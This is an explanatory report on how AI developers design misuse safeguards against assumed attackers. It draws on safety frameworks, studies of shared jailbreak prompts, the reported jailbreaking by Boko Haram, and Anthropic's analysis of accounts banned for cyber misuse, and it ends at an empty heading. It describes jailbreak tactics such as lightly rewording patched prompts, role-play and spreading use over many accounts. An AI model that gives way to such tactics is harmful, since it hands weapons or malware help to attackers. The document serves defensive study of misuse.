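# What observed misuse shows about the attackers AI safeguards should be built to stop

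## What safeguards are designed against, and what developers can see

A *safeguard* is any measure an AI company takes to stop or limit the use of its public models for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's network. Examples include training a model to refuse harmful requests, banning an account and checking a customer's identity. Whoever designs a safeguard has to make assumptions about the people it should stop, including how much they know, how long they will keep trying and how many of them there are. Together these make up the *adversarial assumption*. An assumption that is too weak produces a safeguard that fails against the first capable attacker, while one that is too strong leads the company to spend money and turn away honest customers to stop people who may not exist.

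Evidence about real attackers comes from *observed misuse*, which is harmful or forbidden use that a developer, researcher or authority has detected in real activity rather than in a test. How much weight this evidence deserves depends on how the developer obtained it and which part of the assumption about attackers it concerns.

### Layers of safeguards

Developers rarely rely on a single safeguard. Anthropic's history of its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan with four layers. The first is access control, which gives most customers the standard safeguards and a few customers looser ones after the company has vetted them. The second is a set of *classifiers*, separate models that read inputs or outputs and block or flag those that look harmful. The output classifier updates its score with each token (a word or part of one), so the system can step in before the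 answer is complete. The third is slower monitoring, which runs afterwards and can use more computing. A model that needs little computing might scan everything and pass whatever seems suspicious to a stronger one. The fourth is repair, in which the company looks for new ways around the other layers and retrains the classifiers against them.

By February 2026, the list in Anthropic's risk report also included a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding vulnerabilities, and threat intelligence, the investigation of real misuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a similar approach, with blocking safeguards and monitoring in addition to the model's training.

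A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. In a proposal for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic notes that some allow only minor bad behavior while others allow a wide range of harmful output. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of forbidden requests, and a *narrow jailbreak* works for only one kind. Developers look for both through *red-teaming*, authorized attempts to break a safeguard to measure or improve it.

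An attacker with a good jailbreak can get past the classifiers but may still lose the account a week later, when slower monitoring detects the misuse. A ban does little to stop an attacker with a hundred spare accounts. Asking whether a safeguard would stop "a sophisticated attacker" is too coarse, because an attacker may be able to evade one safeguard but not another.

### The parts of an adversarial assumption

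An adversarial assumption has six parts: skill, resources, number, persistence, access and goal.

Skill includes both knowledge of the harmful field and knowledge of how to get around a model's safeguards, and an attacker may have one without the other. A trained virologist, for example, may be bad at jailbreaking. Resources are money, staff, equipment and computing power. The number of attackers matters because a safeguard that fails once in ten thousand attempts will fail often if enough people try, and because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can post it for everyone else. Persistence is how long an attacker keeps going after refusals and bans.

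Access is how the attacker reaches the model. It might be through an ordinary account, a stolen key, an employee's login or a stolen copy of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It can also be through a *reseller relay*, a service that passes requests from many hidden customers to a model through accounts it controls. The attacker's goal determines how much help they need. For example, a narrow jailbreak can be enough for a thief who wants one working exploit.

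A developer can set each part separately, and different settings lead to different safeguards. In its May 2025 report on protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Anthropic expected attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months. This assumes high persistence but implies little about skill at jailbreaking. It is also why the company worried most about universal jailbreaks, since an attacker with dozens of different questions cannot easily invent a new trick for each one. The same assumption makes slow monitoring valuable, because the company has many chances to notice a project that lasts for weeks. Neither conclusion applies to the thief with the single exploit, who may be gone within an hour.

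### Which attackers the current policies cover

The large developers record many of these settings in frontier safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, from April, the latest version listed by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Both companies tie several thresholds to particular kinds of attacker.

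| Company and harm | Attackers in view | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small groups with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, as thieves of the model |
| Anthropic: new types of chemical or biological weapon | Teams with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | Actors that a credible safety regime binds, as thieves of the model |
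| Anthropic: automated research | Users with the backing of top-tier states; malicious employees, up to the chief executive | Actors that a credible safety regime binds, as thieves of the model |
| Google: CBRN weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Better-resourced actors |
| Google: cyberattacks | No particular skill or budget; the threshold turns on added harm | Well-resourced states, as thieves of the model |

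When Anthropic excluded insiders in May 2025, it explained that it was concerned about large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak more likely than theft to cause this, and few employees could carry out a theft anyway. So the company planned for a large number of attackers and, partly for that reason, could assume they had little insider access.

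The rows for Anthropic overstate what it has promised. Its policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow if competitors do not. For known weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation but does not guarantee it. For new types of weapon, it recommends safeguards that even teams with millions of dollars would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably, along with security of roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND. Its own plan for new types of weapon is more modest. It would make protections at least as strong as those for known weapons, extend them to more uses, and give governments policy advice on early detection, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has committed to stopping such well-funded teams.

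Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber misuse, although the company restricts it heavily in practice. Google does have one. It concedes that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but argues that defenders can automate too and society can adapt, so stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. For CBRN weapons, Google argues that the people who would gain the most from the model are unlikely to be able to steal it. Google also judges that background checks and access restrictions deal well enough with misuse by its own staff.

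"Gain" here means *uplift*, or how much more harm an attacker can do with the model than with the best alternative. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, which makes uplift easier to find. The true uplift may be small if the attacker's best alternative is another company's model with weak safeguards.

OpenAI's rules are still changing. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger monitoring and security, amid early evidence that a coming model called Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company was also preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

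Astra did reach the Critical level. As OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains it, a Critical model with the right tools and access can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. This definition doesn't mention the attacker, but it implies that the attacker's own hacking skill hardly matters. The assumptions about attackers that still matter are who can get access, how many of them there are and what they want. An early critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so committed the company to little. A capability threshold sets when a developer should build a safeguard, but not how much effort by an attacker the safeguard must withstand.

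The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security, and developers write their own documents in response. OpenAI's "Frontier Governance Framework" (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, relates the company's practices to the code and to Californian law. It covers cyber offense, CBRN risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, offers a template based mainly on the chapter, with example wording and blanks for the developer to fill in. METR does not claim that following the template would reduce risk to an acceptable level. A company's own framework is the place to learn which attackers it has in mind when it complies with the code.

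### Two starting positions

These choices reflect two views of where a designer should begin. In the first, the designer sets a *worst-case design target*, which requires a safeguard to withstand the most capable attacker considered plausible, whether or not anyone has observed one. In the second, the designer starts with attackers who have been observed and strengthens the safeguard as the record of misuse changes.

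One argument for designing safeguards against the worst case is that attackers adapt. Most have had no reason to try anything harder than the methods that work against today's safeguards, so their current behavior is a poor guide to what they would do if those methods stopped working. The second argument is that some harms cannot be undone. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, and a developer that waits for one such event before strengthening its safeguards has waited too long. Anthropic followed roughly this reasoning when it activated stronger CBRN protections for Claude Opus 4, a decision it called precautionary and made as the model's performance on its evaluations improved.

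Anthropic applied the same thinking in February 2026, when it set a goal of building a way to find jailbreaks that would match or beat the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it hoped to stay ahead of even state-sponsored attackers with large teams working to break its safeguards. It did not need to catch such a team before setting the goal, which it reached in October.

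Those who would base safeguards on the record of observed misuse point to the legitimate users whom safeguards block by mistake. Cybersecurity is the clearest example. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that attackers and defenders both start by finding a vulnerability, which defenders need to do before they can patch it. A classifier given only the request often cannot tell whether it came from an attacker or a defender. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its generally available models block most cyber work, and that it is still trying to reduce false positives for people who are just writing secure code.

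Its remedy is *trusted access*, which means giving sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. The program, which now has three tiers, helps security firms with time to apply more than it helps students or the volunteers who maintain free software.

Another objection to designing for the worst case is that it has no natural upper limit. Any safeguard will fail if the imagined attacker gets another million dollars, another year or an accomplice inside the company. The designer has to stop somewhere, and without evidence the stopping point is arbitrary. Strict safeguards on one model may also simply cause *displacement*, where attackers move to a weaker or less guarded model, while honest users still face the restrictions. Google accepts a version of this argument. When it judges the risk that remains after its safeguards, it may consider whether other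 public models offer the same capability with less protection.

Google also formally uses observed misuse to decide how strong its safeguards must be. They must be stronger if the history of related events suggests that attempted misuse is likely, but "would not have to be so strong" if it suggests the opposite. Few statements of the second position are as plain as that. Under this approach, safety depends partly on the quality of the historical record.

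In practice, each approach draws on the other. Designers who plan for the worst plausible case need some basis for judging what is plausible. Anthropic appeals to experience when it notes that its well-funded weapons team is the sort that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors". Designers who start from the record of observed misuse still have to guess how attackers will respond to the next safeguard, though tests can help them, for example if they estimate risk from the effort that paid testers need. The disagreement is sharpest over harms that are both unseen and irreversible. The case for learning from the record is much stronger for scams and common break-ins, where a developer can see losses and respond.

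### How misuse comes to a developer's notice

Developers learn of misuse through a few channels. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists automated detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, where the evidence allows, who it was. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the safeguards and sometimes share them. Google (2026) describes a similar mix for its consumer products, with automated systems and human reviewers as well as logs, user feedback, social media and trusted partners. Developers publish some of this work in *threat reports*, which are accounts of misuse they have detected and disrupted.

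Each of these channels misses things, so the record is a filtered sample. In its simplest form:

cases seen = cases present × chance of detection

A hypothetical example shows the problem this causes. In the spring, 1,000 accounts misuse a model and the developer catches 5 percent of them, or 50 accounts. Over the summer, the developer installs a classifier that catches 15 percent, and some attackers give up. In the autumn, 800 accounts misuse the model and the developer catches 120. Its threat report shows misuse more than doubling, even though misuse actually fell by a fifth.

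Real claims about trends face the same difficulty. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the group saw attackers "increasingly" integrating AI into their work in the last quarter of 2025. That may well be right, but a rise in sightings alone can't show whether attackers changed or analysts got better at detecting them.

Some attackers are also more likely to be detected than others, which distorts a developer's view of how skilled attackers are as well as how many there are. If a developer catches one in five careless attackers but only one in fifty careful ones, its files will understate the ratio of careful to careless attackers on its platform by a factor of ten. Internal files therefore probably make attackers look clumsier than they are. Threat reports make the average attacker look more impressive, because they feature unusual cases. Anthropic's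 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that its cases are the most notable and novel the company found, not typical misuse. Published case studies can show that skilled attackers exist, but they provide almost no evidence of how common those attackers are.

Some misuse is hard for any one company to see. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes attackers who combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. A developer may see only a request to tidy up some text, with nothing in it to flag. Privacy arrangements also limit what developers can see, because a company that keeps no record of a customer's conversations has little to review if a tip arrives months later. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system for businesses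 that tries to ease the conflict between privacy and detecting misuse by combining zero data retention with automated monitoring.

Sometimes the detector is off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models to help improve them. This traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which takes the figures from the company's own risk report. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors had no screening capable of stopping even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. This does not show that anyone misused the access, but the absence of classifier flags is not evidence of good behavior, because the classifiers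 were not running.

To estimate how much misuse occurs from the cases it detects, a developer needs to know the chance of detection. It can estimate this by having red-teamers misuse the model through ordinary accounts and counting how many its staff catch, though the result holds only for attackers who behave like the red-teamers. It can also check how many of the accounts named in outside tips its own tools had already flagged. A small overlap suggests that both miss many cases, unless tips and tools tend to pick up different kinds of misuse, which would also keep the overlap small. Even a developer that has observed no attacks of a given type can use an estimate of the detection chance to put an upper limit on how common they are. Without that estimate, it cannot tell whether misuse is rare or its monitoring is poor.

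## Jailbreak-sharing sites and public chat logs

Outside researchers can study attackers without access to developers' own files, because many people who find jailbreaks post them online, and research projects and sharing sites have made millions of conversations with AI models public. However, researchers see only the people whose prompts or conversations became public. The three main studies also use old data, from about 2023 and 2024, so they are a better guide to how people behave than to which prompts work on current models.

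### Who posts jailbreaks

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, the chat platform Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in two open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from tags that users had attached. Three people labeled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

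The team grouped the jailbreaks by counting how many single-character edits would turn one prompt into another, linking the pairs that were similar enough, and running an algorithm that finds clusters of linked prompts. This gave 131 families of similar prompts. About 91 percent of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and on average these small families came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The few larger families averaged 24 accounts and 208 days.

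Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 79 percent did so only once, which Shen and colleagues took as a sign of amateurs. But 28 accounts kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine each and together contributing close to a fifth of the collection. The most active, a Discord account, refined and posted 36 prompts over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models. A developer that assumed low persistence would therefore underestimate the most active accounts, though the assumption fits most of the others.

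The prompts worked well on the models of the time. The team tested five from each of the 11 largest families on questions that OpenAI's rules forbade. A March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 5 percent of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak and 52 percent with one. A prompt's popularity did not reliably predict its success, since 16 of 129 prompts sampled from the smaller families succeeded more than 95 percent of the time across all topics.

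By November 2023, OpenAI had apparently added a defense. The average success rate of prompts from the large families fell from 69 to 10 percent, and the best prompt succeeded only 48 percent of the time. Small changes to the wording brought the best prompt back up to 86 percent, usually within a few tries. So the defense worked much better against people who pasted in an old prompt than against those willing to edit one.

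### How quickly jailbreaks change

A classifier trained on last year's jailbreaks will miss some of this year's. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly detection worsens, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5 percent nine months later. When the researchers retrained it every week on its own predictions, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3 percent over the whole period and wrongly flagged one ordinary request in a thousand.

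These results suggest that universal jailbreaks changed slowly, but that is partly because of how the dataset was built. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks are simulated uses of 76 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. For each day, the team drew ten prompts, half the time favoring those with the most votes (as a novice might) and half the time those gaining votes fastest (as an experienced user might). Most of the rest came from the collection by Shen and colleagues. The team also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or try to evade it, and left out narrow jailbreaks and those that take several messages.

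The retrained detector did far worse on two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from its training data. Among the attacks that got a harmful answer, it caught 14 percent of one kind and 10 percent of the other. A second system, which tested whether a suspicious prompt would also get answers to other harmful questions, caught 79 and 51 percent. A detector could therefore stop nearly every jailbreak on the sharing sites and still offer little protection against someone with a new method.

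Piet and colleagues discarded 1,036 of the 2,674 distinct prompts that the earlier collection had labeled as jailbreaks, because these were single-purpose role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to draw out explicit content. A large share of the people on these sites in 2023 apparently wanted a model to write explicit fiction. Counting them as attackers gives a group that is larger, and probably less skilled and less dangerous, than the one a weapons safeguard is meant to stop.

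### A claimed ceiling on sophistication

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) makes the boldest claim from public data. It argues that jailbreaks by ordinary people have a practical limit on their complexity, and that developers can aim to beat human attackers rather than prepare for endless escalation. If that were right, it would be a strong reason to move away from designing safeguards for the worst case.

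They began by pooling six public datasets, with 2,224,629 conversations in all.

| Dataset | Conversations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 1,000,000 | General public |
| WildChat | 990,372 | General public |
| ShareGPT | 90,665 | Users who chose to share their ChatGPT conversations |
| GRT2 | 72,050 | Red-teaming event at the hacker conference DEF CON 32 |
| OASST2 | 65,143 | General public |
| GRT1 | 6,399 | Red-teaming event at DEF CON 31 |

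The researchers then labeled each conversation using automatic toxicity scores, which run from 0 to 1 and estimate how offensive a text is. A conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user's side and the model's side scored above 0.5, as an unsuccessful one if only the user's side did, and as normal otherwise. This gave 36,288 successful and 73,941 unsuccessful jailbreaks, together about 5 percent of the total. The labels deliberately don't take into account what the user intended, because intent is hard to measure.

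They then drew a more balanced sample of 103,981 conversations and computed 12 measures of complexity for each. These included message length, variety of vocabulary, how far a compression program could shrink the messages, how hard they were to read and how well a small language model could predict the words. They compared three types of conversation in pairs on each measure, making 36 comparisons.

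For each comparison they calculated an effect size called Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is the value for a randomly chosen item of one type, and Y is the value for a randomly chosen item of the other. A delta of 0 means that neither type tends to score higher, while 1 or −1 means that one type always does. The team treated anything between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible. The mean across all 36 comparisons was 0.016. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.016 means that X is larger than Y 50.8 percent of the time.

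The mean overstates the similarity because positive and negative effects cancel. Successful jailbreaks differed from normal conversations by 0.20 in length and −0.18 in variety of vocabulary, which average to 0.01. The number of comparisons in the negligible range, 33 of 36, is more informative.

Creo and colleagues also looked for change over time in WildChat, the largest dataset with dates. Users' messages did not become more toxic or more complex, but the model's replies became less toxic in June 2023, which they attribute to model updates. They also found that none of the measures followed a power law, a pattern in which extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. They took this as further evidence of a bound.

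This argument has several problems, the biggest of which is its use of toxicity as the label. Toxicity measures offensive language, and a dangerous request can be polite. If a chemist politely asks how to make a nerve agent and gets a clear, professional answer, neither side is toxic, so the conversation counts as normal. Swearing at the model because some code won't run may count as an attempted jailbreak.

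The two earlier studies give some idea of how large these errors could be. Shen and colleagues scored replies to forbidden questions with a similar tool and the same cutoff. Only 0.01 percent of the replies to the oldest and most widely spread family of jailbreaks were toxic, and even for the family that demanded profanity in every sentence, the figure was only about 22 percent. Some of those replies were refusals, but most jailbreak attempts on that model worked, so a toxicity score must have missed many successes.

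The opposite error, counting ordinary conversations as jailbreaks, looks common too. While cleaning a sample of WildChat, Piet and colleagues read the 1,200 prompts that had led a model to produce toxic output and found only 54 jailbreaks. They used different software from Creo and colleagues and were mainly interested in universal jailbreaks, so the figure doesn't carry over exactly, but it suggests that many of the 36,288 "successful jailbreaks" were just offensive conversations. If the jailbreak group contains many ordinary chats and the normal group contains some real jailbreaks, the two groups will look alike whatever attackers are doing.

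The measures have a different weakness because they describe the text, not the work that went into it. Someone may have spent weeks testing a short, plain prompt, and anyone can paste in a long, elaborate one. The power-law test doesn't establish a ceiling either, because the alternatives the team considered, exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit. They only make extreme values rarer, and those are the values that matter for catastrophic harm.

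Most of the conversations come from the general public, and a spot check by Creo and colleagues found that even in the red-teaming and ShareGPT data, most conversations were not jailbreak attempts. Someone planning a serious crime has good reason to avoid a service that publishes its logs, so the data may underrepresent such people. The team accepts part of this, noting that researchers might develop more sophisticated jailbreaks that laypeople could then copy, and calls the present balance fragile.

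People who were openly offensive to chatbots in 2023 and 2024 wrote much like everyone else, and in WildChat they didn't become more elaborate when the model started giving fewer toxic answers. This can help developers decide how to filter abuse from the general public, but it should have almost no effect on their assumptions about weapons or serious hacking.

### Why most attackers keep it simple

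A better argument for expecting simple attacks comes from economics. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) tries to explain why most internet users escape harm each year despite poor security. It argues that someone who attacks large numbers of people has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth.

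Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes the condition as

E(G) − C > 0

where E(G) is the average gain over all attacks, including the failures, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. Many attacks that are technically possible fail this test. Applied to jailbreaks, it means that a thief will develop an elaborate new method only if the extra gain over a free prompt from Reddit pays for the extra work.

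Some evidence that attackers use simple methods comes from attacks on older kinds of machine learning. Academic researchers often fool a model by computing gradients, which show how to change an input to push the model toward a wrong answer. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved this technique. They also obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. In a sample of 100 of these pages, the attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a logo, according to the summary in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). That paper also reports that in its team's own tests of AI products, basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes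 better. State hackers have also managed with simple role-play prompts.

The phishing sample consists of pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would miss any attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The economic argument also has limits, which Herley acknowledges. It covers criminals who want money. If the gain is unlimited or the cost is zero, the condition rules nothing out, and he considers defending against every attack appropriate in high-assurance settings. A group that wants to kill people doesn't need to make a profit. It will still prefer an easy method, but if that method stops working, it may keep trying long after a thief would have given up. The argument is therefore useful for predicting which methods attackers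 will use while simple ones work, but much less useful for predicting what the most committed would do against a stronger safeguard.

### One finder, many copiers

Even for ordinary crime, the cheapest method that works may be one that somebody else spent months developing. Suppose that finding a jailbreak takes F hours, that n people use it, and that copying it takes each of them c hours. The average cost per user is

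F/n + c

If a skilled person spends 200 hours on a jailbreak and 2,000 people each spend five minutes copying it, the average time spent is about 11 minutes per person. Unskilled attackers can therefore use skilled methods if someone else has developed and shared them.

In the 2023 data collected by Shen and colleagues, Reddit's main jailbreak forum had about 13,500 members, but only 183 accounts had posted a jailbreak there. Readers far outnumbered posters, though many were surely just curious, and nobody knows how many used what they read. The team also found five prompts that succeeded more than 95 percent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for over 240 days.

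As Herley points out, though, an attack that reaches millions of people also alerts defenders. Users of one family of jailbreak prompts that began on Discord explicitly asked others not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. It took 109 days to reach the sharing websites and 142 to reach Reddit. Researchers will tend to find such prompts late or not at all, so collections of public jailbreaks probably understate what careful groups have.

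A developer therefore needs to know how good the best shared jailbreak is and how long it keeps working after people start to pass it around, rather than how skilled the typical jailbreak user is. Fast repair can make up for some initial weakness, particularly against people who copy a prompt and can't adapt it when it stops working. It helps less if the jailbreak stays private, or if a single successful use is enough to do the harm.

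### Open publication, markets and a trained group

From September 2023, websites supplied more than three quarters of the new jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected. By late 2023, some users had also begun to offer jailbreaks as a service, packaging a jailbreak with a model so that others could use it without any setup.

By 2026, people were also publishing jailbreaks on X. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, blame this partly on the bounty programs at OpenAI and Anthropic, which forbid participants to discuss what they find without permission. Other companies may offer no proper channel. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave repeat a warning from Anthropic that without well-paid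 legitimate channels, a malicious researcher may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. This warning is based on incentives rather than data on how many jailbreaks are sold, and both writers work in the field that would benefit from better channels. They also report research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models, so simple methods still worked.

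The most worrying report of copying involves the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said both main factions used chatbots including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and help design explosive devices. To get around safeguards, the factions used jailbreaks, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

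ISIS has reportedly offered training in prompting and jailbreaking since 2023 and taught Boko Haram commanders to get past safety filters, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that ISIS supplied one faction with encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions and that the factions set up AI teams of five to 20 people. Juelich thinks similar training has probably reached other ISIS affiliates.

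This testimony comes from a small number of people who have left the group, and there are no chat logs to check it against. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) says the interviews took place in 2025 and 2026. The interviewees had already left by then, so some of them may have been describing older models with different safeguards. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users got around "some safeguards". One former member described simply asking how to build a bomb and getting an answer, so some models may not have required a jailbreak.

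The interviews also don't establish how much chatbots helped the group, since it had been making bombs long before chatbots existed. The reported uses were conventional, although some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

Even so, the report suggests that developers should plan for terrorists who are organized and persistent, not just isolated beginners who give up after a few refusals. The sharing sites of 2023 seem to have attracted many hobbyists, most of whom posted once and left. Boko Haram, if the interviews are accurate, had paid accounts, dedicated staff and outside trainers, and kept at it for years. Its members didn't have to be good at discovering jailbreaks, because ISIS could teach them methods that already worked.

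## Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse

Attackers who never post their methods online still leave records with the company whose model they use. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used such records to study 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that an attacker's apparent skill was a poor predictor of how worrying their use of the model was. This matters for the adversarial assumption because developers often describe the attackers they plan for by training or expertise.

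### Choosing and classifying the accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its threat intelligence team. It banned other accounts for cyber misuse in the same year, but the researchers kept only accounts with enough detail to identify the attacker's methods. This requirement probably favors busy accounts, since someone who asked two vague questions, or spread a project over 20 accounts, would have left much less detail in each account.

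For each account, the team summarized the activity and matched the methods in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of cyberattackers' methods. In the catalog, a tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at some stage, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. Many techniques have sub-techniques. For example, writing malware (T1587.001) is a sub-technique of "Develop Capabilities" (T1587). If a user asked Claude to write a password-stealing program and then to disguise it from antivirus software, the account would get at least two entries. The team recorded 13,873 entries in total, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

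A shared catalog lets other people compare Anthropic's cases with their own, but the results depend on the catalog's categories. The most common tactic in the study was defense evasion, which 84 percent of the accounts used. In late April 2026, about five weeks before the study came out, MITRE split that tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to its *Updates* (2026). The catalog also has no entry for an AI agent that decides its own next step during an attack, the behavior that worries Guru and colleagues most.

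### How the risk score works

The researchers gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

- Threat (up to 35 points) covers how clearly the user intended harm, their technical skill, their attempts to avoid detection and other signals from threat intelligence.
- Vulnerability (up to 35 points) covers how much the model could contribute to the harm and how the user reached it. The most points go to the API, which lets other software send requests to the model, and to Claude Code, a coding tool that can run commands itself, because both can automate an attack.
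- Impact (up to 30 points) combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgment of the actual or potential consequences.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack missing any of them fails. But Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve the most attention, and for that purpose a zero may only mean that nobody has found a victim yet. Three accounts with made-up scores show the difference.

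| Hypothetical account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal who builds working malware, with no known victim | 28 | 27 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Beginner who accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Minor nuisance | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |

Multiplication ranks the nuisance first and ignores the other two, which are based on cases the researchers describe. Addition ranks the nuisance last.

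Because the score is a sum, very different cases can get the same total. A malware author who has hurt nobody and a less capable attacker who has emptied a company's database might both score 55. The researchers acknowledge that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It also does not measure uplift, because no part of it compares Claude with the attacker's best alternative.

### What the attackers wanted from the model

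Most of the activity was preparation. Guru and colleagues report that 560 accounts, or 67 percent, used Claude to develop malware. About 65 percent used it to disguise files or code, and 55 percent used it to disable or get around security tools. Far fewer used it once they were inside a victim's network. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or going from one breached machine to others on the same network.

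Those 54 accounts had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample, and the technique they shared predicted a high score better than any other. It makes sense to worry more about someone working inside a hospital's network than about someone writing a program at home. But the result partly reflects how the accounts were scored, since classifiers and investigators will usually rate a live break-in as more harmful than a script. Confirmed losses would be a better test of whether these attackers did more damage.

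About 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code. Attackers may prefer a tool that can run commands, but the way the team chose accounts may also have raised this figure. A coding session leaves a long record of files and commands, so investigators can document it more easily than a short chat.

Users who used only the chat interface, only the API or only coding tools had about the same level of risk. This is a little surprising because the risk score adds points for using the API and Claude Code. Perhaps those points are few, or perhaps investigators documented chat accounts only when the content was alarming. Either way, the study gives developers no reason to monitor chat less closely than the API or coding tools.

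The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Requests for help searching a breached system for accounts rose by 8.9 percent and requests for automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while requests for phishing (tricking people with fake messages) fell by 8.6 percent. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in each half.

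Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. Scoring could also have contributed, since identical behavior could have received different scores if Anthropic changed its classifiers during the year. A more capable model would also raise the score of someone who kept making the same requests, but in that case the actual danger would have grown, even if the attackers hadn't changed.

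Nearly all of the accounts at medium risk or above were rated medium. The *2026 DBIR* (2026), the annual Data Breach Investigations Report from the telecommunications company Verizon, covers 793 accounts from an earlier version of the dataset that lacked the last month. Anthropic had rated fewer than 1 percent of them high or critical. The rise therefore mostly reflects ordinary attackers moving from low to medium risk, and is little evidence of whether the most dangerous ones became more common.

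### Skill as a guide to danger

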